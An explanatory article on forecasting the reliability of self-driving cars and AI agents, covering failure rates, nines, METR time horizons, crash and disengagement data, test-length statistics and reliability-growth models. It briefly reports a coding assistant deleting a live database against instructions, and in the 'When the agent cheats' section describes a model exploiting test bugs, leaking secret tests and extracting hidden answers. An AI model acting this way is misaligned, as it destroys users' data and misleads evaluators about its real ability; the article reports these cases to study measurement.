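# Forecasting the reliability of autonomous systems from past trends, and the limits of exponential projections

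## Reliability, exposure and doubling time

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Most attempts to forecast the reliability of such systems concern self-driving cars and AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It carries out instructions on a computer by looking up information, running code, calling other software, and changing files or accounts.

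People forecast the reliability of autonomous systems because supervising them takes time. A test car with a safety driver saves nobody's time, and neither does an agent whose every action a colleague has to check. The supervisor can leave only when failures are rare enough for the job. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can still be a decent assistant, because somebody reviews its work, but that nobody should let it run alone. One of their cases is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

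Forecasters cannot test the systems of three years from now, so they draw a line through past reliability measurements, extend it, and read off the date at which it crosses the required level.

### Reliability, exposure and failure rate

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, without failure, over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. For example, a self-driving car might be 98% reliable over a 100-mile trip on dry motorways in daylight. The figure would be different in snow or over 1,000 miles.

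Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition carries over directly to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by a route it had no permission to take, and it is unclear whether that run failed. Nobody can list in advance the web pages and requests an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, trust the classical methods more, but add the condition that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the prompt or the tools change. This matters for forecasts because a trend in AI agents covers a series of different systems, whereas the textbook case is one machine whose faults engineers repair one after another.

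Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures. For cars the natural unit is the mile; for agents Pan and colleagues suggest hours of task time or the number of calls to other software. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. Suppose that fleet A has 40 failures in 1,000,000 miles and fleet B has 10 in 50,000. Fleet B has fewer failures but is less reliable, because it fails once every 5,000 miles on average, compared with once every 25,000 for fleet A. Pan and colleagues studied 479 disengagements (moments at which a test car leaves autonomous mode) that four companies reported from California roads between December 2017 and November 2019, and found that raw counts rank the companies differently from counts per mile.

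If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of covering a distance *d* without failure is e^(−d/M), where *M* is the mean distance between failures. Fleet B averages 5,000 miles between failures, so it has a 98% chance of completing a 100-mile trip without failure, but only a 37% chance of covering 5,000 miles.

### Nines and repeat success

Percentages become awkward at high reliability, so engineers count nines instead. Each added nine cuts failures tenfold, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The Technium, Kevin Kelly's blog, illustrates this with power cuts. A supply that works 99.9% of the time is out for about one working day a year, and one that works 99.99% of the time is out for about an hour.

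A count of nines means little without its unit of exposure. Fleet B's 98% reliability per 100-mile trip is 1.7 nines per trip, or 3.7 nines per mile. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation regulators' target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour of flight. For agents the usual unit is the task, so an agent with three nines that handles 1,000 tasks a day fails about once a day.

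How many nines are enough depends on how much harm a failure does. In *New Paper*, the essay that announced their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the bar for unsupervised work in high-stakes settings at three to five nines. They present this as a judgement, without a derivation, but it gives projections a target.

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Repeat success, written pass^k, is the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. Suppose two agents each average 60% success. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its repeat success over five attempts is still 60%. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its repeat success over five attempts is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but not the second, because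 it is equally likely to fail on any task.

### Capability and the time horizon

Capability is the hardest or longest task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, and it differs from reliability. A pocket calculator, for example, is highly reliable but has almost no capability.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the most familiar measure of AI agents' capability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a competent person two hours. The human time measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically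 several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the measure to self-driving and to the use of ordinary computer programs.

METR estimates a system's horizons by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) success curve to its results. The curve plots the probability of success against the time a task takes a human. For example, a hypothetical agent might succeed on 95% of six-minute tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The same agent would then have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of thirty minutes.

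A 50% time horizon could mean that a system always completes half of the tasks of that length, or that it completes each of them half of the time. Real systems fall in between. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it attempts such a task many times, the chance that every attempt succeeds is therefore about one in three, which is far higher than if each attempt were a coin flip but still too low to leave it unsupervised. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, warned that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at 98% success or better.

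### The projection formula

Doubling time is the calendar time in which a quantity doubles, if its growth is exponential. An agent whose horizon went from 30 minutes to 4 hours in 18 months has grown eightfold. That is three doublings, so its doubling time is six months. The projection follows directly:

value later = value now × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

With a horizon of 2 hours now and a doubling time of 6 months, the formula gives 4 hours after six months, 8 after a year and 16 after eighteen months. Turned round, it gives the wait for a target:

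months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ value now)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 83.5 times the present 2 hours, or 6.4 doublings. If each doubling takes six months, the agent reaches 167 hours in a little over three years.

This growth appears as a steepening curve on an ordinary chart and as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios rather than equal differences, so 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours are evenly spaced. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, and on a logarithmic axis every doubling also has the same height, so the line rises at a constant rate. In symbols, log₂(value later) = log₂(value now) + months ÷ doubling time. The slope is one over the doubling time, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line.

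Even when the trend on such a chart is a straight line, some stretches may be harder to climb than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ very little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

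Errors in the formula's two inputs, the current horizon and the doubling time, affect the forecast differently. If the agent's horizon today is one hour instead of two, it reaches any target one doubling time later, which is six months here, however distant the target is. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. With a doubling time of seven months, the agent reaches a horizon of one working month after about 45 months instead of 38, and with four months, after about 26. METR's own estimates span that range, from about seven months over the whole period since 2019 to perhaps four in 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found the doubling time more robust than the horizons, which is useful for long projections. The doubling time changed by less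 than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, that would move the forecast by about seven months.

Exponential growth can also close large gaps quickly. Ramez Naam thinks these charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work, but he concedes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At six months each, those would take less than three and a half years.

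### How long a nine takes

Failure rates obey the same formula with the sign reversed. If the failure rate halves every six months, then

failure rate later = failure rate now × 2^(−months ahead ÷ 6)

A nine is a factor of ten, and ten is 2 to the power of 3.32. Each further nine therefore takes 3.32 halvings, or about 20 months. For an agent that now fails on one task in ten:

| Months from now | Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
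|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 40 | 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 60 | 99.99% | 4 | 1 |
| 80 | 99.999% | 5 | 0.1 |

Steady exponential progress adds nines at a constant pace, but on a chart of success rates it appears to level off. If failures halve every six months, a system that starts at 90% gains nine percentage points in the first 20 months and only 0.9 in the next 20. It would reach the three to five nines that Rabanser and colleagues ask for in 40 to 80 months. If failures halve only once a year, that would take 80 to 160 months, or about 7 to 13 years.

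The choice of scale can determine a reliability forecast. Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their own reliability scores, on an ordinary axis, would reach 100% in three years. They don't believe that forecast, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures, or each added "nine" of reliability, to be about as hard as the one before. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving software team, agrees. VentureBeat quotes him as saying, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." But the table measures months, not work, so it fits this view only as long as developers put in about the same effort every month. If a team moves on to new features after the second nine, the third will come later than projected.

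Doubling the time horizon also doesn't halve the failure rate. If the invented agent's horizon rises from two hours to four and its success curve keeps its shape, failures fall from 20% to 11% on half-hour tasks, but only from 50% to 33% on two-hour tasks. A published doubling time for horizons therefore can't be used directly in the formula for nines.

Whether a date from these formulas can be trusted depends on three questions. The first is how long the doubling time stays constant before the trend changes or can no longer be measured. The second is whether reliability rises with capability, so that systems with longer horizons also gain nines, or improves separately and more slowly. The third is how accurate past forecasts based on such curves have been, for self-driving cars and for machine learning.

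## What to count as a failure, and how much testing the count needs

The projection formulas need a starting value, either a failure rate or a time horizon. Measuring either one requires deciding which events count as failures and what exposure to divide their number by. For self-driving cars, that choice can change the failure rate tenfold for the same set of incidents. It also affects how much testing is needed, because measuring the rate of fatal crashes takes far more miles than measuring the rate of scraped bumpers.

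### Disengagements

Since 2014, companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads have had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, limited the term to cases where the technology detects a failure or safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also had to report the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month, so anyone could plot miles per disengagement over the years.

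The word "requires" is a problem because somebody has to judge whether a takeover was necessary. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, so drivers often take over when nothing would have gone wrong. Software also hands over control when one of its many self-checks fails, and these failures are often harmless. A careful company replays each takeover in a simulator to find out what the car would have done.

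Suppose a fleet drives 500,000 miles with 100 takeovers. Replays show that 85 were harmless, 10 would have been dangerous if another car had been near, and 5 would have ended in a collision. The fleet has one takeover per 5,000 miles, one dangerous mistake per 33,000 miles or so (counting the last 15 takeovers), and one avoided collision per 100,000 miles. A company that reports all its takeovers will look twenty times worse than an identical company that reports only the avoided collisions.

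In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations, the California DMV describes the rule more broadly than the rule's text does. It writes that companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the text would have filed different numbers for the same driving than one that followed the DMV's reading.

The roads a company tests on affect its miles per disengagement as much as its reporting habits do. Suppose the same car has one disengagement every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and one every 2,000 miles in a city centre. A company that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs will report about 10,500 miles per disengagement, and one that does 90% in the city centre will report about 2,200. If the first company switches to the second company's mix of roads, its reported figure will fall to about a fifth of what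 it was, although its software is unchanged.

This makes real declines hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of Uber's robotaxi plans, used DMV data to show that Nuro, a self-driving company, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The drop is too large to be chance, given 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second. But worse software, harder roads and more cautious drivers would each produce it, and the two totals aren't enough to determine the cause.

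Companies have complained about the measure for years. Claims Journal (2020) quotes Waymo as saying that disengagements give no relevant insight into its system, and Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's technology chief, as calling it "a myth" that they show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Companies have an interest in playing down a public count of their problems, but Vogt's complaint deserves more weight because Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134%.

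The series' worst fault for a forecaster may be what it leaves out. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports cover only testing on the state's public roads. They exclude simulation, tests in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. Once a company's cars are good enough to carry paying passengers, the record no longer includes those miles, but it still includes test miles in new places and with new vehicles.

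The DMV has now dropped the measure. Its listed replacements include system failures, vehicles that get stuck, crashes, miles driven and hard braking. Hard braking means that the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Nobody has to judge whether the event was serious, which should make companies easier to compare, but the count also includes correct responses, such as braking hard for a child. Counting system failures still takes judgement, because the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines one as a malfunction that prevents the system from "reliably performing" its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Forecasters can't join the new counts to the old ones, so the California trend has to start again.

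### Crashes

Crashes depend less on a test driver's caution, and they are what people want to avoid. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report their fleet size or mileage, and the agency warns that it has not adjusted the counts for exposure. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), only Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so researchers can't calculate a useful crash rate for the others.

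Even when the mileage is known, the crash rate depends on what counts as a crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied the federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They started with 1,692 records, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents away from public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on the car, which left 736. For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, or about 160 crashes, roughly a tenth of the original number of records.

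The last step is subjective, as Teoh and colleagues admit. They needed it because human drivers don't report every crash either. More than half of US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. A fair comparison therefore has to leave minor bumps out of both counts.

In their results, the police would have heard about 35% of Cruise's reported crashes and 18–19% of other companies'. Minor crashes can predict serious ones only if the ratio between them is stable, and here the share of more serious crashes differed by about a factor of two between companies.

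### How METR scores an AI agent

AI agents have no public record of failures in ordinary use comparable to California's, so forecasters mostly rely on tests. METR's time horizon takes six steps to measure.

1. METR assembles software tasks, each with a result that a program can check. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take.
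3. The AI agent attempts every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts it at about eight runs per task.
4. A program scores each run as a success or a failure.
5. METR fits a logistic curve to the scores, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis.
6. It reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the curve.

The curve in step 5 has the form

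chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). The hypothetical two-hour agent described earlier, with its 80% horizon of 30 minutes, has a *β* of 1. With a *β* of 0.5 the curve would be flatter, and the same agent's 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes.

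In this procedure, the exposure is one attempt at a task of a given length, and a failure is any run that doesn't pass. A run that leaves a small bug and a run that deletes the user's files each count as one failure. The score has no equivalent of crash severity, so the time horizon gives forecasters no direct information about severe failures.

A few tasks can also shift the whole fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, give or take 15 points. The model had failed every task between two and four hours long, and fitting those failures lowered the logistic curve for shorter tasks too. The essay objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples. METR's larger task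 set partly addresses that criticism, but the newest models have reached the lengths where tasks are fewest.

### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, Step 4 turned out to matter more than any other part of the procedure, though it looks like the least controversial. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its standard agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

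METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why that interval is so wide.

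The gap is easier to judge in doublings. From 11.3 to 71 hours is 2.7 doublings, and from 11.3 to 270 is 4.6. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who counts cheating as success will predict any given milestone about 18 months earlier than one who counts the same runs as failures. If horizons double every seven months, the difference is 32 months.

Cheating should count as a failure when measuring reliability, because someone who asks for working software and gets a trick that passes the tests hasn't got what they asked for. The answer is less clear when measuring capability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting the run as a failure would then understate what it can do. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Because earlier models cheated less, changing how cheating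 is counted moves the latest points on the chart much more than the older ones, which changes the slope of the trend as well as its level.

### The rule of three

Once the failure is defined, the next question is how many trials a tester needs. Suppose that a system attempts *n* independent tasks and never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a tester rejects any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

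(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure, and statisticians call it the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most about 3%.

Turned round, it gives the length of the test:

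| Success rate to show | Trials needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

Each additional nine of reliability requires ten times as many trials. Failures during the test raise the number further. To show 99% success, a tester needs 473 trials if one fails and 628 if two do.

A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. The chance is 22% for a system that fails half as often and 74% for one that fails a tenth as often. Testers will therefore often reject systems that meet the target, especially if they insist on a perfect record.

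Unless a program can check the results, showing that an agent can work unsupervised takes a lot of human supervision. If a person needs five minutes to decide whether the agent did a task properly, 299 checks take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250. The checks needed for five nines would occupy one person for more than 12 years.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If an agent succeeds in eight out of eight runs of one task, the tester learns that it can do that task, but hardly anything about whether it can do other tasks.

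### How many miles a car needs

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Waymo's own safety research was based on a little over 220 million driverless miles in July 2026, according to Axios.

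Those 275 million miles show only that the rate is below a limit. To estimate the rate itself, a company has to observe some deaths. At 95% confidence, the random error in a count of *k* events is about 1.96 ÷ √k of the count, so an estimate within 20% of the truth takes about 96 events. At one death per 92 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive.

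Less severe events need less driving. Templeton's rough rates for human drivers in the United States give an idea of the range, with the other columns calculated from them:

| Event | Human drivers: miles per event | Miles without an event to match them | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor collision | 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| Crash reported to the insurer | 250,000 | 750,000 | 24 million |
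| Crash reported to the police | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 48 million |
| Crash with an injury | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | 144 million |
| Fatal crash | 80 million | 240 million | 7.7 billion |

This is why forecasters like minor events, despite the problems with counting them. A company can fit a yearly trend to minor collisions after a few years of testing, but it would have to wait decades to fit one to deaths.

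The table also helps to judge official thresholds. California now requires makers of heavy self-driving trucks to test for at least 250,000 miles with a safety driver before they apply to test without one, and up to 200,000 of those miles may be outside the state. If a truck covered that distance without any collision, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one collision per 83,000 miles. That is roughly Templeton's human rate for minor collisions, and the test would provide very little evidence about serious ones. The DMV also asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from engineering and simulation, so it does not depend on the mileage alone.

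### Whether testing can ever be enough

In 1993, two papers on the software in aircraft and nuclear plants had already come to much the same conclusion. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that black-box testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation demands. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. They also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and assuming that the versions won't fail together, because testing cannot show that the failures are independent to the necessary degree.

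Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the limit with a different argument. If a system has run for *t* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running another *s* hours without failure is t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Testing of this sort therefore supports confidence only about a future period roughly as long as the system has already run.

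The assumption that "nobody knows anything else" is weak, since engineers usually have other evidence, perhaps from simulation, design analysis or an earlier version of the system. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, agree that road testing alone takes an infeasible number of miles, but object that earlier calculations ignored such knowledge. Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates these probabilities as the miles come in. But few people can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result more optimistic than anyone intended.

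In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this figure", and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops the method further for cars and presents it as a way to reduce unintended misuse of Bayesian statistics.

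In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence θ that the true rate is at most *ε*, and wants to show that it is at most a less demanding figure, *p*. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*. After *n* miles without a failure, the odds that the claim is true are

θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(n × (p − ε))

and 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1. Take Kalra and Paddock's human death rate for *p*, and a rate ten times lower for *ε*. An assessor who is 90% sure of the lower rate before testing needs about 76 million miles without a death, and one who is 80% sure needs about 159 million. But one who is only 50% sure needs about 300 million, which is more than the 275 million that the classical method asks for. And one who is already 95% sure needs no miles at all.

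The method can shorten the test considerably, but the reduction comes entirely from the prior. If the evidence for the 90% is poor, the 76 million miles are much weaker evidence than they seem. This weakness is greatest for the autonomous systems discussed here. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining confidence in software, which makes road evidence more important. Simulation helps only as far as it resembles the road. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion, but had driven only about 20 million real ones.

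A test of 76 million miles will also span several software versions, and strictly speaking, testing starts from zero with each one. To avoid starting again, a company needs to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and that argument again depends on prior evidence.

### The ceiling of METR's tasks

The same arithmetic limits agent tests much sooner, because long tasks are expensive to make. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If an agent completed all five, the exact version of the rule of three would give an upper limit of 45% on its failure rate. A perfect score would therefore show a success rate of at least 55% on tasks of that length, barely enough to establish a 50% horizon. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. A perfect score on those would show a success rate of at least about 91%, or one nine.

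To show 99% success on 16-hour tasks, METR would need an agent to complete 299 such tasks without a failure. Timing one skilled person on each task would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, before any AI was tested. The fitted curve avoids this by using results from shorter tasks, but it assumes that success keeps falling in the same smooth way beyond the lengths with good data.

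Faulty tasks and scoring programs limit how high a success rate a test can measure. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, a perfect agent scores 98%, and nobody can use the test to tell a true success rate of 99% from one of 99.9%. Scoring errors have a similar effect. If a scoring program wrongly rejects 1% of good answers and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones, an agent with a true success rate of 99% scores 98.1%, and one with 99.9% scores 98.9%. A tenfold drop in the true failure rate therefore reduces the measured failure rate by less than half.

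A trend fitted to those scores would flatten near 99%, and a forecaster might conclude that AI progress had stalled. Errors in the test hardly matter at 50% success, which is one good reason METR uses the 50% horizon. They are also a reason to be careful about using a test designed to measure 50% success as the basis for forecasts about 99%. Anyone using a test to measure two or three nines should first check the failures by hand. If most of them are mistakes in the test, it can't measure higher reliability.

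### Signs that a measure has stopped working

Measures usually become unreliable gradually, and the chart continues to look normal for a while. The simplest warning is a result beyond the test's range. METR marks every horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster can use the projection formula to estimate when agents will reach that limit. In the earlier example, the formula put the two-hour agent at 16 hours after 18 months. A new test takes time to build, so work on it has to start well before then.

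Another warning sign is that small technical choices change the answer. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a mathematical penalty that restrains the fitted curve when data are thin. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. But because the correction mainly affects the latest points, it lowers the slope of the trend, and the difference grows the further the trend is projected.

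A wide interval shows more plainly that a measurement can't place a model on the trend. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the runs in which it cheated, is 13 to 11,400 hours. That is almost ten doublings, or more than three years of progress at four months per doubling.

A change in reporting rules can also distort a trend, even when every individual count is correct. In June 2025 NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for the less serious crashes of automated vehicles and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. The number of reports should fall after that date even if the cars haven't improved, and anyone who fits a line through both periods will mistake some of that drop for progress. The remedy is to apply one definition to the whole series. Teoh and colleagues did this by reading the individual crash descriptions, but they consider that method unsustainable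 as the number of crashes grows.

If nobody can recount the old data, the forecaster can only end the series at the last sound measurement and project from there. But with a doubling time of four months, ending the series a year early means extrapolating three more doublings.

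## Fitting the trend against calendar time or against accumulated use

The projection formula uses calendar time, which means assuming a fixed rate of progress per month. Engineers who improve machines by testing them usually plot reliability against the amount of testing instead, such as total miles driven for a self-driving car. The two methods can fit past data equally well and still give very different forecasts, and the forecasts differ most when a company changes how much it tests.

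### Reliability growth in engineering

Engineers improve a new machine by running it until it fails, finding the cause, changing the design and running it again. In 1964 J. T. Duane studied records of this kind of testing for aircraft accessories. At each failure he divided the total running time by the number of failures so far. When he plotted these averages against running time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. Many other engineers have since seen the same pattern, according to NIST, the US standards agency. A straight line on that kind of chart is a power law:

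average time between failures = K × T^α

Here *T* is the total test time, *K* is a constant for the machine, and *α* is the growth slope. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for *α* in industry.

With a slope of 0.4, ten times the testing multiplies the average time between failures by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Suppose a machine has failed 20 times in its first 1,000 hours, an average of once every 50 hours. After 10,000 hours it will have failed about 80 times, or once every 126 hours. Adding a nine of reliability, which means increasing the average time between failures tenfold, takes 10^(1/0.4), or 316, times the testing. It takes only 46 times as much with a slope of 0.6, but more than 2,000 times as much with a slope of 0.3, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate of how much testing is needed.

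Testing becomes less productive because the common faults show up first. A fault that stops the machine every 100 hours will appear in the first week, while one that stops it every 10,000 hours may take more than a year of continuous running to appear. The NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* explains the diminishing returns the same way.

Duane's average has a drawback, because it includes failures from faults that engineers have already fixed. In 1974 Crow turned Duane's line into a statistical model of the current failure rate. Failures arrive at random, at a rate that depends on the test time so far:

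failure rate = μ × β × T^(β−1)

*μ* sets the scale and *β* equals 1 − α. The machine is improving if *β* is below 1 and getting worse if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the failure rate is constant. Adding up the failure rate over time gives μ × T^β expected failures, so the current time between failures is Duane's average divided by *β*. In the example, the machine averages about 126 hours between failures over its whole history, and dividing by 0.6 gives a current figure of about 209 hours. Crow's version lets engineers calculate confidence intervals and test whether the curve fits. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems, Crow's version became the standard model in Pentagon purchasing.

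Both formulas imply an infinite failure rate at zero test time, so engineers have to choose a starting point, according to a reliability manual on the website of SaRS, a British society of safety engineers. The choice changes the slope. Suppose a fleet's miles between failures rise 2.5-fold as its public record goes from 100,000 to 1,000,000 miles. The slope appears to be 0.4. If the company had already driven another 100,000 miles on a private track, the true range is 200,000 to 1,100,000 miles, and the slope is 0.54.

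### When the two axes agree

Suppose reliability follows Duane's power law, and total use *U* doubles every *D* months. Then

U = U₀ × 2^(t/D)

after *t* months, and putting this into the power law gives

time between failures = K × U₀^α × 2^(α × t/D)

If miles between failures grow as total mileage raised to the power α, and total mileage doubles every D months, then miles between failures grow exponentially with a doubling time of D ÷ α months. For example, if a fleet's total mileage doubles every 6 months and its growth slope α is 0.4, its miles between failures double every 15 months. A forecaster who has only the dates and the failure rates will see a clean exponential trend and may never learn that it depended on the growth in mileage.

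Economists know the same result from manufacturing costs. Wright's law is a power law in which cost falls by the same percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)*, Sahal first pointed out in 1979 that exponentially growing production and exponentially falling costs together produce Wright's law.

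Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik tested both laws, along with several others, in 2013. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting (2024)* describes their data as prices and production for 62 technologies, mostly in energy, chemicals and information technology. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. Under Sahal's result, the two laws should perform similarly if production grows exponentially, so a good fit against dates can't show that time is the cause.

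Trends fitted against calendar time and against accumulated use give different forecasts once use stops growing exponentially. Suppose a fleet now drives 10,000 miles between failures, with the same slope of 0.4, and its total mileage has been doubling every 6 months. Its monthly mileage could keep doubling at that rate or stay at today's level.

| Months from now | Miles between failures, if monthly testing keeps doubling | Miles between failures, if monthly testing stays level |
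|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 30 | 40,000 | 18,200 |
| 45 | 80,000 | 20,700 |
| 60 | 160,000 | 22,900 |

If the monthly amount of testing stays constant, the next doubling of reliability takes 40 months instead of 15, and the one after that takes another 19 years, even though the engineers are working as well as before and the company has cut nothing. A forecaster who assumed that reliability would keep doubling every 15 months would overestimate it by a factor of seven after five years.

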